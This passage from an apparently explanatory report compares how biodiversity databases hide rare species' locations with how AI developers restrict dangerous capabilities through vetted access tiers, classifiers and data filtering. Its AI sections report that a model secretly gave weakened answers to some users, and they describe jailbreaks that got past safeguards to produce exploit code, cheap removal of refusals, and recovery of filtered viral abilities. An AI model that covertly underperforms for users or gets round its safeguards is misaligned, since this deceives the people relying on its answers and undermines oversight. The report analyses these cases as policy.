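iNaturalist leaves the choice to individual observers. The person who photographed the orchid always sees its true location, and can share it with users they trust or with the managers of projects they trust. This respects the observer, and a volunteer who has met a project's managers may judge them better than any department could. But an observer who has never met them has little to go on. A dealer could start a plausible-looking project and invite people to join. With no custodian in between, the protection of a species depends on its least suspicious observer.

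### Delays, closed circles and missing owners

A scientist writing a paper can reasonably wait two weeks for exact locations, but a fire crew deciding where to cut a firebreak can't. The federal policy therefore suggests giving the exact locations of small populations to state agencies or local councils even when the public can't have them. New South Wales gives its councils and fire service this access in advance. It makes sense to approve people with a predictable need before they ask, because an emergency is a bad time to start vetting them.

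The rules also vary in ways that have little to do with risk. New South Wales routinely licenses environmental consultants. Older terms for Western Australia's NatureMap website reserved advanced access for research and conservation planning and excluded commercial use, while another branch of the same department sold detailed localities to consultants. Applicants may not be able to find out what the rules are. *Communicating Biodiversity Data Restriction Rationales* (Kaehrle, Jackson and Eschenfelder, 2025) examined 43 databases that automatically restrict some species and found that most, but not all, explained why in a formal policy.

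Vetting by profession also favours people whom the custodians already know. Chapman cites 62 interviews with archaeologists and zoologists, who generally wanted to keep their data from the public but share it with colleagues. In Sweden's national reporting system, Artportalen, only the observer, the committee that checks records and a few selected officials can see the full record of an especially sensitive species. *Making particularity travel*, a study of how Swedish officials use citizens' observations, describes a civil servant who may find that a record needed for a decision isn't fully accessible. If officials can lack full access, an amateur who has guarded an orchid meadow for years has an even weaker formal claim to it, though that amateur may be the person most likely to notice a stranger digging up the plants.

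Sometimes there is nobody to ask for access. eAtlas, an Australian environmental data service, warns that institutions often keep sensitive datasets without describing them publicly, so future researchers don't know they exist. Later custodians may not know why their predecessors restricted the data or on what terms. The problem is worse where release requires the owner's written permission, as it does for some South Australian datasets, because an owner such as a society can't give permission once it has dissolved. The safest fix would be for every owner to name a successor when handing over the data, because without one a restriction meant to last five years can become permanent by accident.

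### Has an approved user ever leaked a location?

None of these policies and studies documents a case of an approved user leaking a sensitive species' location. This is only weakly reassuring, because none of them was designed to find one. A leak would also be hard to recognise, since a thief could have learned of the site in many other ways.

The nearest case involves wild pigs, which are invasive rather than endangered. *A globally-distributed alien invasive species poses risks to United States imperiled species* reports that hunters have a history of using data on the pigs to find them, trap them and move them elsewhere for hunting, which greatly interfered with efforts to eradicate them. The study doesn't specify whether the hunters had permission to see the data or found it in public sources. Either way, it shows that people do exploit species records when they have a reason to.

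Custodians' own mistakes are better documented. The Atlas of Living Australia called accidental releases "an ever-present threat that manifests regularly" when explaining why the country needed a national approach, though it gave no count. Vetting applicants can't prevent errors by people who already hold the data. According to the federal policy, any restriction is difficult to enforce once the data are public.

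Licences mostly rely on the user's honesty after the download. NSW DCCEEW's *Sources of BioNet Atlas data* explains that the department ties each licence to a user's login and forbids sharing sensitive locations. The login identifies who received the data, but if several licensees received the same coordinates, a leaked copy won't show which of them leaked it.

Custodians could make copies traceable by giving each recipient slightly different coordinates. This is a suggestion, and none of the policies above includes it. Changing the fifth decimal place of the latitude and longitude would give a hundred possible versions of a single site, all within about fifteen metres of one another. Chapman would object to any false coordinate, with some reason, so the custodian would have to tell users about the change and state the extra uncertainty. If police found one of those versions on a poacher's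 phone, they would know which recipient to question first. But the method would trace only copied coordinates, so it would miss a collector who used them to find the orchid and then recorded a new location there.

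## What does hiding locations cost science and conservation?

A researcher who can't get the exact records has to work with the public ones, which are good enough for some purposes. A county checklist needs only the county, and iNaturalist leaves the true county on an obscured record, as users explain in the forum thread *Is iNat Actually Helping Scientists?*. But a species distribution model needs accurate coordinates, because it looks up the temperature, elevation and vegetation at each record's location, then finds other places with similar conditions. If the coordinates are wrong, the model learns from places where the species may never have lived.

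### Two tests of iNaturalist's method

The most direct test is a South Korean study, *Impact of obscured data on species distribution models* (2025). Researchers gathered exact location records for three endangered animals: the gold-spotted pond frog, Reeves' turtle and a lizard called the Mongolia racerunner. They uploaded the records to iNaturalist, which replaced each location with a random point in the same 0.2-degree cell, and then compared the obscured points with the true ones. The obscured points put the animals at different elevations and in different habitats, and models built from them predicted different ranges than models built from the true points did.

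Korea's geography helps explain why. At its latitude, the cell measures about 22 by 18 kilometres, and a random point in it is on average more than ten kilometres from the true location. South Korea is mountainous, so a frog found in a lowland rice field can easily be mapped to a wooded hillside.

Contreras Díaz, Nori and colleagues (2023), in *Well-intentioned initiatives hinder understanding biodiversity conservation*, tested how many records must be obscured to make a model misleading. They chose three amphibians from the mountains of central Argentina, including one with a tiny range and one that is widespread there. They modelled the climate each species needs, first with exact records and then with 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the records obscured by iNaturalist's method. The estimated ranges and climatic needs were misleading even when the obscured share was "low". The lowest share they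 tested was 25%, so the experiment doesn't show that a handful of obscured records would make results from a large dataset misleading.

Each experiment covered only three species and measured changes in a map. Neither tested whether a bad map led to a bad decision, such as putting a reserve in the wrong valley. But Contreras Díaz and colleagues also found that iNaturalist has supplied most of GBIF's records of threatened vertebrates since 2011, so anyone who models such a species from GBIF data is likely to encounter the problem.

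### Why some species suffer more than others

An earlier simulation, *The interplay of various sources of noise on reliability of species distribution* (Soultan and Safi, 2017), found much less damage for some species. Soultan and Safi invented four species and placed them on a map of Africa, so they knew each true range exactly. The most tolerant species could live in 80% of the range of environmental conditions and the most specialised in only 20%. Soultan and Safi drew between five and 200 records of each species, moved them one, two or three grid cells in random directions, and fitted five kinds of model. A cell on their finer grid was about six kilometres wide, so these displacements were similar to iNaturalist's.

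For the two more tolerant species, maps made from displaced records agreed closely with maps made from exact ones, and as few as ten records could give a useful range. For the two specialists, the agreement weakened as the displacement grew, and collecting more displaced records weakened it further. A record moved ten kilometres will probably still land somewhere a tolerant species could live, but it may well not land somewhere a specialist could.

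Much of this damage didn't show up in the usual test scores. Modellers often grade a model by how reliably it ranks places where the species occurs above places where it doesn't. For a specialist species with more than 20 records, displacing the records hardly lowered this score. The specialist occupies a small part of Africa, so a map that puts it in roughly the right region separates it well from the rest of the continent, even if the details are wrong. Soultan and Safi could see the errors because they had drawn the true ranges themselves. A researcher with obscured records of a real species might get a high score for an inaccurate map.

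*Optimising occurrence data in species distribution models* (Moudrý, Bazzichetto and colleagues, 2024) reviews the wider research on location errors and finds mixed results. In some studies models performed well despite the errors, while in others they became less accurate. The landscape explains some of the disagreement, because the climate may hardly change over ten kilometres of plain but can change completely over the same distance in the mountains. The species' mobility also affects the results. In one study the review describes, a model of the band-tailed pigeon became only slightly worse as location errors grew, whereas models of virtual species that couldn't move deteriorated quickly.

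The Argentine and African results are therefore compatible, and suggest that obscuring locations does little harm to a continental map of a widespread bird but a lot of harm to a map of a mountain frog. Unfortunately, many of the species most worth hiding are specialists, like the gecko on its limestone hill.

### Lost precision, false points and unaware users

When iNaturalist obscures a location, it makes the location less precise and replaces it with a false point, and the user may not know about either change. These problems have different remedies, but the experiments mostly measured their combined effect.

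Any blurring loses precision. On a climate map with one-kilometre cells, a record rounded to 0.1 degree could belong to any of about 100 cells, and a record obscured by iNaturalist to any of about 400. Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues, who include iNaturalist staff, say in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data* that obscured coordinates are often unusable for fine-scale questions, such as which habitat a species prefers. They consider less precise records acceptable for summaries of a state or county.

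A modeller could switch to a coarser climate map to match the imprecise records, but this didn't improve the models in one simulation that Moudrý and colleagues cite. The modeller could also drop those records, but the smaller sample can do more harm than the errors did. Moudrý and colleagues regard the choice between more records and better ones as an open question.

Random false points can do further damage by making one site look like many. Suppose fifty people photograph the only colony of a rare plant. If a database rounds the coordinates, all fifty records will share one location, and a modeller will probably treat them as one site. iNaturalist would scatter them across about 400 square kilometres, so the plant would seem to grow at fifty sites with a wide range of soils and slopes. Neither experiment compared random points with rounded ones, so they don't show how much damage rounding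 would have avoided. The Korean team could find out fairly easily by rounding its original records and running the models again.

The same team checked 170 peer-reviewed articles that used iNaturalist records and found only four that acknowledged the site obscures some of them. It concluded that most researchers don't know this. That is plausible, but the count doesn't prove it, much less show that the other 166 articles are wrong. Some may have studied common species with no obscured records. Others may have discarded every record with a large stated uncertainty, which removes the obscured ones even if the researchers didn't know why they were imprecise.

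iNaturalist sends GBIF an explanatory note with each obscured record. Still, in the thread *Obscured data exported to GBIF*, someone planning a model had to ask how accurate such records would be, and another user replied that the coordinates were fake.

Unawareness is probably the easiest problem to fix, because modellers can allow for an error if they know its size. They can give imprecise records less weight, or use them to build the model and save the exact ones for testing it. Moudrý and colleagues recommend the second approach, partly because doubtful records in one study did far more harm in the test data than in the training data. They also note that many species records have no documented uncertainty. A clearly labelled obscured record may therefore be more useful than an old museum record with an equally large but undocumented error.

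Researchers who do read the labels still lose data. *Using unstructured crowd-sourced data to evaluate urban tolerance of terrestrial native animal*, a study of wildlife in and around Los Angeles, excluded every species with more than 60% of its records obscured. The exclusion was sensible, but it left the study without an estimate of how well those species tolerate the city.

Hidden data can make a study harder for other scientists to check. In *A Dark Future of Endangered Mountain Species, Parnassius bremeri, Under Climate Change*, Koo and Park published their code and climate data but withheld the butterfly's locations because Korean law forbids publishing them. In *Zooming In*, Seuren, Droog and colleagues could publish their species records only in five-kilometre squares, under the rules of the national database that supplied them. Anyone can read the code behind these studies, but without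 the exact records they can't reproduce the original maps. Callaghan and colleagues warn of a similar gap in archives of iNaturalist data, because a researcher whom observers trust with true coordinates may not pass them on.

### What a missing record does outside a model

Volunteers often record threatened species where official surveyors don't go. GBIF's *Risks and rewards* summarises Soroye and colleagues' 2022 study of threatened species on iNaturalist. In some regions, volunteers had recorded up to four times as many threatened vertebrate species as were previously known. About 30% of the observations came from land that was presumably mostly private. If iNaturalist hides one of these locations, an agency may have no survey of its own to consult.

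The agency may then pay for a survey that somebody has already done. Tulloch and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of withholding data, along with the risk that a developer will destroy a site without knowing what lives there, but they don't quantify either.

In *deobscuring australian species iucn statuses*, the reviewer who reopened many Australian locations describes a danger similar to the quarry on the gecko's hill: builders could clear land for housing before anyone obtains the true coordinates. A reader who surveys sites for wind farms replied that this was less likely than it sounded, because consultants usually begin by listing every species recorded within 50 kilometres of a project. iNaturalist moves a point by less than 30 kilometres, so a plant on the site would still be on the list. The reader thought the bigger problem was that developers and governments usually don't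 care what the surveys find.

That reply shows why a careful survey can still work with blurred locations, but some surveys are careless. Callaghan and colleagues cite a review of environmental impact reports that found 28 cases where the writers treated a lack of iNaturalist records as evidence that a species was absent. The review doesn't attribute these mistakes to obscuring. But obscuring would make them more likely, because an observation with an uncertainty of 29 kilometres won't normally appear in a search of one small reserve. iNaturalist leaves out records that are too imprecise for the area searched, according to *Things to be aware of*, a user's guide to the site for researchers.

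Hidden or false locations can also distort estimates of extinction risk. Tulloch and colleagues warn that withheld records can make a species seem rarer than it is. They cite reassessments of birds found only in Bolivia or Australia, in which shared records allowed accurate assessments of up to two-thirds of the species examined, whose status would otherwise have remained uncertain. This is good evidence that assessors need location data, though they may not need to get it from a public map.

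Random points can cause the opposite error. The Red List takes account of the area a species occupies, which assessors usually count in squares two kilometres wide. The invented plant with a single colony occupies one such square, or four square kilometres. After iNaturalist scatters its 50 records across about 40 squares, the plant will seem to occupy about 160 square kilometres. The area limit for the most endangered category is ten square kilometres. An assessor who overlooked the labels could conclude that the plant was much safer than it is, though a good assessor would probably notice the problem.

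Hiding locations sometimes protects nothing. The Australian reviewer found common, widespread plants in Western Australia that iNaturalist was hiding because of their Red List status. The site was also hiding 41 records of the sulphur-crested cockatoo, a bird with no restrictions in Australia, because somebody had once misidentified each of them as a threatened Asian cockatoo. iNaturalist keeps such records hidden because three dishonest users could otherwise reveal a rare animal's location by relabelling it as a pigeon. The precaution is reasonable, but it means that protecting one species can hide records of another.

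One contributor to the iNaturalist forum had heard researchers complain that the site hides too many plants nobody poaches, but had heard none complain who study species at real risk. These are one person's impressions, but they suggest that a shorter list of sensitive species would avoid much of the harm to science and conservation without helping poachers.

### What publicity did for the coelacanth

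South Africa's coelacanths are the main example of openness helping science and conservation. Scientists once believed that these slow-growing fish had died out about 60 million years ago. In 2000, divers saw some off South Africa's coast, and researchers later tagged several. Marine reserves and research money followed the publication of the fish's locations. Tulloch and colleagues add that the publicity helped bring about fisheries measures, and that the research has benefited many other species in southern Africa.

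The figure of over US$6 million for the research programme comes from a personal communication from A. Paterson of the South African Institute for Aquatic Biodiversity. It measures government funding and doesn't show how many coelacanths the programme saved.

The effect of publishing the coordinates is also hard to separate from the effect of the news. A fish once thought extinct would have made headlines even if the reports had said only that it lived off the South African coast. Managers needed exact locations to draw the boundaries of a reserve, but researchers could have given them those privately. Public coordinates may have helped other scientists join the research and made the discovery more vivid.

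The risk was also unusually low, because most collectors can't reach coelacanths, and accidental capture by fishing boats threatens them far more than poaching does. A reserve can reduce accidental capture, so publicity about the fish helped counter its main threat. The case is a good argument for publishing the locations of species that few people can reach, but a much weaker one for species that are easy to take, such as a succulent that anyone can dig up with a trowel.

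### How hard is it to get the exact record?

Defenders of obscuring can point out that the exact locations still exist. The Australian reviewer calls them "by no means lost, just more difficult to access", while *Things to be aware of* describes some obscured data as "effectively forever lost". Both can be right, because how hard it is to get an exact location depends on who hid the record.

When iNaturalist hides an Australian species automatically, the Atlas of Living Australia still receives the true location and can share it with approved researchers. A contributor to the forum describes applying as fairly quick and straightforward. But the Atlas doesn't share locations that observers themselves chose to hide, even when it has them. A researcher who wants those must contact the observers one by one, and *Things to be aware of* warns that many have stopped using the site, don't answer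 or have died. Contreras Díaz and colleagues also complain about how many people a researcher may have to ask, and urge iNaturalist to simplify the process.

American state agencies have had trouble getting true locations even for records that the site hides automatically. The user who started the forum thread described a state herpetologist, a specialist in reptiles and amphibians, who had to track down individual observers and preferred HerpMapper, a smaller site that gives state scientists direct access. The complaint is second-hand, but someone replying on behalf of iNaturalist agreed that there were "definitely issues" with getting true locations to the state agencies that track rare species. The site is now testing a scheme in California in which applicants must show that they work for a suitable agency and explain why they need the data, while academics must supply something like a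 thesis proposal.

Elsewhere, agencies can set up a project on iNaturalist and ask observers to trust it with their hidden coordinates. The owners of one wildlife project state in *Obscuring sensitive species data* that they still receive exact locations this way and use them for management decisions. But this depends on volunteers joining and choosing the right settings. Vermont Atlas of Life's *a note on geoprivacy and adjusting your settings* explains that the project's biologists can't see the hidden coordinates of observations it gathers automatically from people who haven't joined, so many important records of rare species are of limited use to them. A Florida conservation project also appeals to observers in *obscured coordinates* (2022), telling them that an uncertainty of more than 29 kilometres makes their records "much less useful".

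A request to a single custodian can be simpler. In *Identification of Goldenseal (Hydrastis canadensis L.) Habitat and Indicators in Pennsylvania, USA*, Houston, Burkhart and colleagues studied a medicinal woodland plant that the state classes as vulnerable. They obtained exact coordinates under a data use agreement and used them to build their models, but published only coarse locations, so anyone who wants to check their work in full will need an agreement too.

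None of these sources counts how many requests fail or how much work researchers abandon because they can't get the data. Even a fairly high response rate could leave a biased sample. If half the observers of a rare frog reply, the researcher will have exact locations mainly from people who still use the site. Older records, which could show where the frog used to live, will be harder to recover.

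## How are dangerous AI capabilities and research withheld today?

AI developers also give some people more access than others, but they usually withhold an ability rather than a fact. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch off an ability overnight, for one customer or for everyone, whereas a museum can't take back an orchid's exact coordinates after releasing them.

### From slower publication to controlled access

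OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 only delayed publication, and the company itself decided when to release each version. Watching for misuse between releases was sensible, but it could only show what people did with a weaker model than the one about to come out.

Structured access, which Shevlane set out in 2022, does not assume that the public will eventually get the weights. Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a developer that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, limit how much they use it, improve the safeguards, cut off a customer or retire the model. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer their strongest models only as hosted services, so they mostly have to decide who gets access and what those users can do.

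### A model for about fifty organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. The model was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that let an attacker break in) and writing exploits (programs that use those flaws). Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

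Anthropic instead gave the model to organisations it chose, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The total is about 50, though some news reports gave it as 40. The partners use the model through Anthropic or a cloud provider to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. The aim is to give them time to fix what they find before attackers have a similar model.

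In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare. The main criterion, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), is that a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Similarly, New South Wales shows its fire service where fire-sensitive plants grow, because people who have to protect something need to know more about it than the public does. Neither rule ensures that everyone at the chosen organisation is honest, though Anthropic also requires partners to meet its security standards, which presumably helps.

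Outsiders can't check how well Anthropic applies its criterion. The company declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access.

Anthropic never gave a date for reviewing the restriction, but it said it hoped to release models of this class to everybody once it had strong enough safeguards. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built such safeguards. On 9 June it announced that its safeguards were now robust enough and released a model of this class. The work was presumably well advanced by 2 June, so the two statements may contradict each other less than they seem to. Still, nobody outside the company could have predicted the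 release from the condition it had published.

### Users who prove who they are

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, opened in February 2026 and began with individual users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code may want to fix them or exploit them. The request looks the same either way, so OpenAI also checks who is asking. Ecological agencies reached much the same conclusion about requests for orchid locations.

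In April OpenAI added tiers that gave users access to more capabilities as they completed more verification. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, far more than Anthropic was then admitting. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Any programme that rejects applicants does this to some extent, though OpenAI's larger numbers make each refusal less commercially damaging.

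OpenAI described three levels of access for GPT-5.5, its main model that spring. Anyone could use the ordinary model to review code for flaws and patch them. Verified defenders got the same model with safeguards that interfered less with jobs such as analysing malicious software or checking whether a reported flaw was real. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a limited preview. It was meant for people who attack systems with the owner's permission and may need a working exploit to show that a flaw matters.

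OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last factor probably favours established firms, much as vetting by profession favours scientists a museum already knows. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass access on to customers. Buying a contract does not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

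OpenAI has since tightened the checks. *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports that users of its later security models, called Daybreak, must verify their identity, accept continuous monitoring and sign a binding agreement. Since September they have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. In a test described in the same article, the standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of security requests. The version in a tier called Daybreak Blue answered about 2%, so on that test users gained almost nothing by getting into the tier. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3%.

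Anthropic has moved towards OpenAI's approach. Since 6 October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
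| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

An individual must show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without industry accreditation can apply for the middle tier if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can supply recent evidence of its work, such as a report with the client's details removed. Anthropic warns that it usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile as evidence. Anthropic and the US government review every top-tier application together. The British network that shares wildlife records asks for much less, since applicants don't have to prove who they are on its form.

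Anthropic also sets rules for how approved organisations protect their accounts. The two higher tiers require background checks on staff, devices that the organisation controls and login methods that resist phishing. These rules guard against someone stealing an honest user's access, a danger that the ecologists' licences mostly do not address.

Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. If it sees a violation, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. This gives it more control than New South Wales has over a consultant who already knows where the orchids are, but restricting access doesn't remove exploits the user has already saved.

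All three tiers of the programme include the Mythos models. A freelance bug hunter with a passport can therefore apply for a stronger model than the one Anthropic gave to about fifty organisations in April, though the stronger model's safeguards against offensive work stay on. In November Anthropic added the newest version. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes it as available only through this programme and a similar one for the life sciences.

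Access for biologists has widened more slowly. OpenAI offers its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and it considers their biosafety and security controls. Anthropic developed its own programme with the US government. When it announced the first participants, it said that other biology and chemistry researchers would still be limited to its less capable Opus models.

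### A weaker model answers instead

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Glasswing partners received that day, but with more safeguards. The most important are classifiers, separate AI systems that check what a user asks and what the model writes. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

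The same thing happened to suspected attempts at distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). In Shevlane's terms, this is a reproduction control, because a good enough imitation would have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

Like a rounded coordinate, a substitute answer from the older model still gives the user something true and often useful, with less of the part that could do harm. But a museum that rounds to 0.1 degree knows exactly how much detail it has removed, while Anthropic has to estimate how much less dangerous the older model is on each kind of request. This comparison is this report's inference, and Anthropic doesn't make it.

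Users can also try to get around a classifier by wording a request in an unusual way, which is known as jailbreaking. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a range of dangerous abilities, without finding one. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch people before they do much harm.

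Partly for this reason, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests it believed were harmless. A user who finds a small gap in the safeguards is then likely to reach only some of this harmless material. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the safety margin in biology was so wide that Fable 5 launched with almost every biology question blocked. The company judged that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

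In August, after consulting experts and retraining the classifier, Anthropic cut how often biology questions fall back from Fable 5 to an Opus model by about 85%. People can now ask Fable 5 to explain a blood test, but questions about virology, toxicology or molecule design still go to an Opus model. The next version allowed more security work. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone may use it to find vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them, and programmers should see about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards.

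*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weakened answers to users who asked for help building advanced AI models, without telling them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and disclosed it in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying it imposed the restriction because recent models can speed up their own development.

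Researchers objected within hours, including some who usually support Anthropic on safety, and the company soon apologised. It explained, in a statement that Willison also quotes, that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, while an invisible one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic now considers the invisible safeguard the wrong choice, and the affected requests go visibly to Opus 4.8.

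A secretly weakened answer has the same fault as a random point on a map, because the user may mistake it for the best available answer and build on it. It is arguably worse than iNaturalist's points, which come with a label and an uncertainty figure. Anthropic's argument for secrecy had some merit, since wrongdoers can learn from a notice where the safeguard is. Chapman accepts a similar risk when he tells museums to disclose that they have withheld a locality.

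### The patch without the model

Since August, some customers have been able to benefit from a Mythos model without giving it instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a user can then steer the model towards harm. A business that uses Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, selects code for the Mythos model to examine in the background. The business receives a list of flaws, with a severity rating and a suggested fix for each, but can't ask for an exploit.

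Anthropic's verification programme applies a similar rule to security firms that work for clients. A firm's staff may use the model, but its clients get only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers instruct the model themselves.

eAtlas suggested much the same for ecological data that nobody may share, with the original team answering questions on other people's behalf. The arrangement is safe only if the answer is. A list of flaws in a company's private code mainly helps that company. The same list for a popular open-source program, which anyone can copy, could help somebody attack everyone who runs it. Anthropic describes the product as a way for customers to scan code they own, without explaining how it checks this. By letting anyone look for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, it seems to have decided that finding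 a flaw is much less dangerous than writing the exploit.

### When a government decides

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

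When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost no additional capability, and Chapman's rule that information readily available elsewhere can't count as sensitive would have been a reason against the ban. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and agreed that other public models posed the same risks.

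The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained another classifier, which stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming more often. Ordinary users lost all access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks because of a dispute about one use. A government can therefore reverse the release of a hosted model as easily as the developer can.

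OpenAI limited access to a model at the government's request before releasing it widely. AP (2026) reports that from 26 June the company offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the Trump administration, about 20 at first. OpenAI didn't name them. It said the model didn't cross the company's risk threshold, and that this kind of government approval shouldn't become the long-term default. It expected to offer the model more widely within weeks.

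An executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary scheme that let officials examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but nobody had yet worked out the details. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got access, without any law, process or oversight.

Anthropic responded to its own ban by proposing a common way to judge jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. An assessor would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. The first and last criteria are close to what herbarium staff already ask about an orchid, namely how much its location would help a collector and who already knows it. With agreed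 scores, officials and companies could at least focus their disagreements on specific points.

### Leaving material out of the training data

Most of these controls fail on an open-weight model, because someone who runs their own copy doesn't have to log in or keep the classifier. Toh and Jain cite researchers who also trained away a large Meta model's refusals with less than $200 of computing.

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This is difficult for hacking, which depends heavily on understanding how software works, because a model needs the same understanding to be good at programming.

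Filtering may work better for specialised facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of a fairly small language model. The model still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, while the safeguards in models trained only to refuse failed far sooner. But the model could still use dangerous information included with a question.

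Biologists have filtered genetic data in a similar way. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute in California and its partners, was trained on DNA from across the tree of life, and its weights are public. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data. But the missing sequences are still in public databases. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) retrained Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect people and recovered some of the ability its developers had tried to leave out.

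Anyone with the missing material, some skill and enough computing power can undo this kind of restriction without permission. The developer can't strengthen the filter in copies people have already downloaded. Filtering also withholds the ability from everyone, so an honest vaccine researcher can apply for an unfiltered version only if the developer trains and keeps one.

### Papers with some of the data locked away

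Researchers sometimes have to withhold parts of a study rather than a model. In October 2025, *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann and colleagues in a team led from Microsoft. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous. The team used AI tools to redesign harmful proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, and found that the software missed many of them. Before publishing, the team worked with the software's makers to improve the checks.

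The paper describes the weakness and its fix, but omits the data and code that would help someone get an order past screening. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds these and sorts them into tiers by hazard. Applicants must give their name, institution and purpose. Biosecurity experts review each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material.

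Microsoft's arrangement with IBBIS also allows IBBIS to declassify material that is no longer dangerous, and provides for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work. Many restricted ecological datasets lack these provisions, which is why some no longer have anyone who can grant access.

Lindenmayer and Scheele thought that a paper on a dangerous virus would have little left without its methods. This paper keeps its main value without such details because most readers only need to know that the checks had a gap.

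Companies hold back some of their research tools too. Anthropic built software to help its Glasswing partners find vulnerabilities faster, and shares it only with trusted security teams that ask.

### Reasons, review dates and appeals

Chapman asks museums to attach a review date to their restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI explain at some length why they restrict dangerous abilities, but neither attaches a review date. Anthropic still loosened its biology safeguards within two months. By comparison, Australia's environment department tells its custodians to review restricted datasets every two to five years.

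Competition is probably a large part of why companies correct needless restrictions so quickly. Each harmless request that a company blocks may send a paying customer to a rival, whereas a museum loses nothing when it leaves a species' location blurred unnecessarily. But competition also gives companies a reason to loosen necessary restrictions, and it does the least to correct needless ones that affect few users.

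A security firm that Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence. Anthropic then decides again, and neither its programme nor OpenAI's describes an appeal to anyone else. In Britain, by contrast, a panel of experts hears objections to the list of sensitive species, but not complaints from people refused a particular record. Toh and Jain would let independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, decide which models belong in which tier. A company that wanted to be among the first 20 customers for GPT-5.6 Sol had no independent body to appeal to and no published criteria to cite.

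## What is known about the harm that AI access enables and the cost of restricting it?

A company that turns away an applicant assumes that open access would help wrongdoers more than the refusal hurts honest users. Researchers have tested part of this assumption in biology, using a kind of experiment that is missing for plant poaching. They gave some people AI help, withheld it from others, and compared what each group managed to do.

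### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

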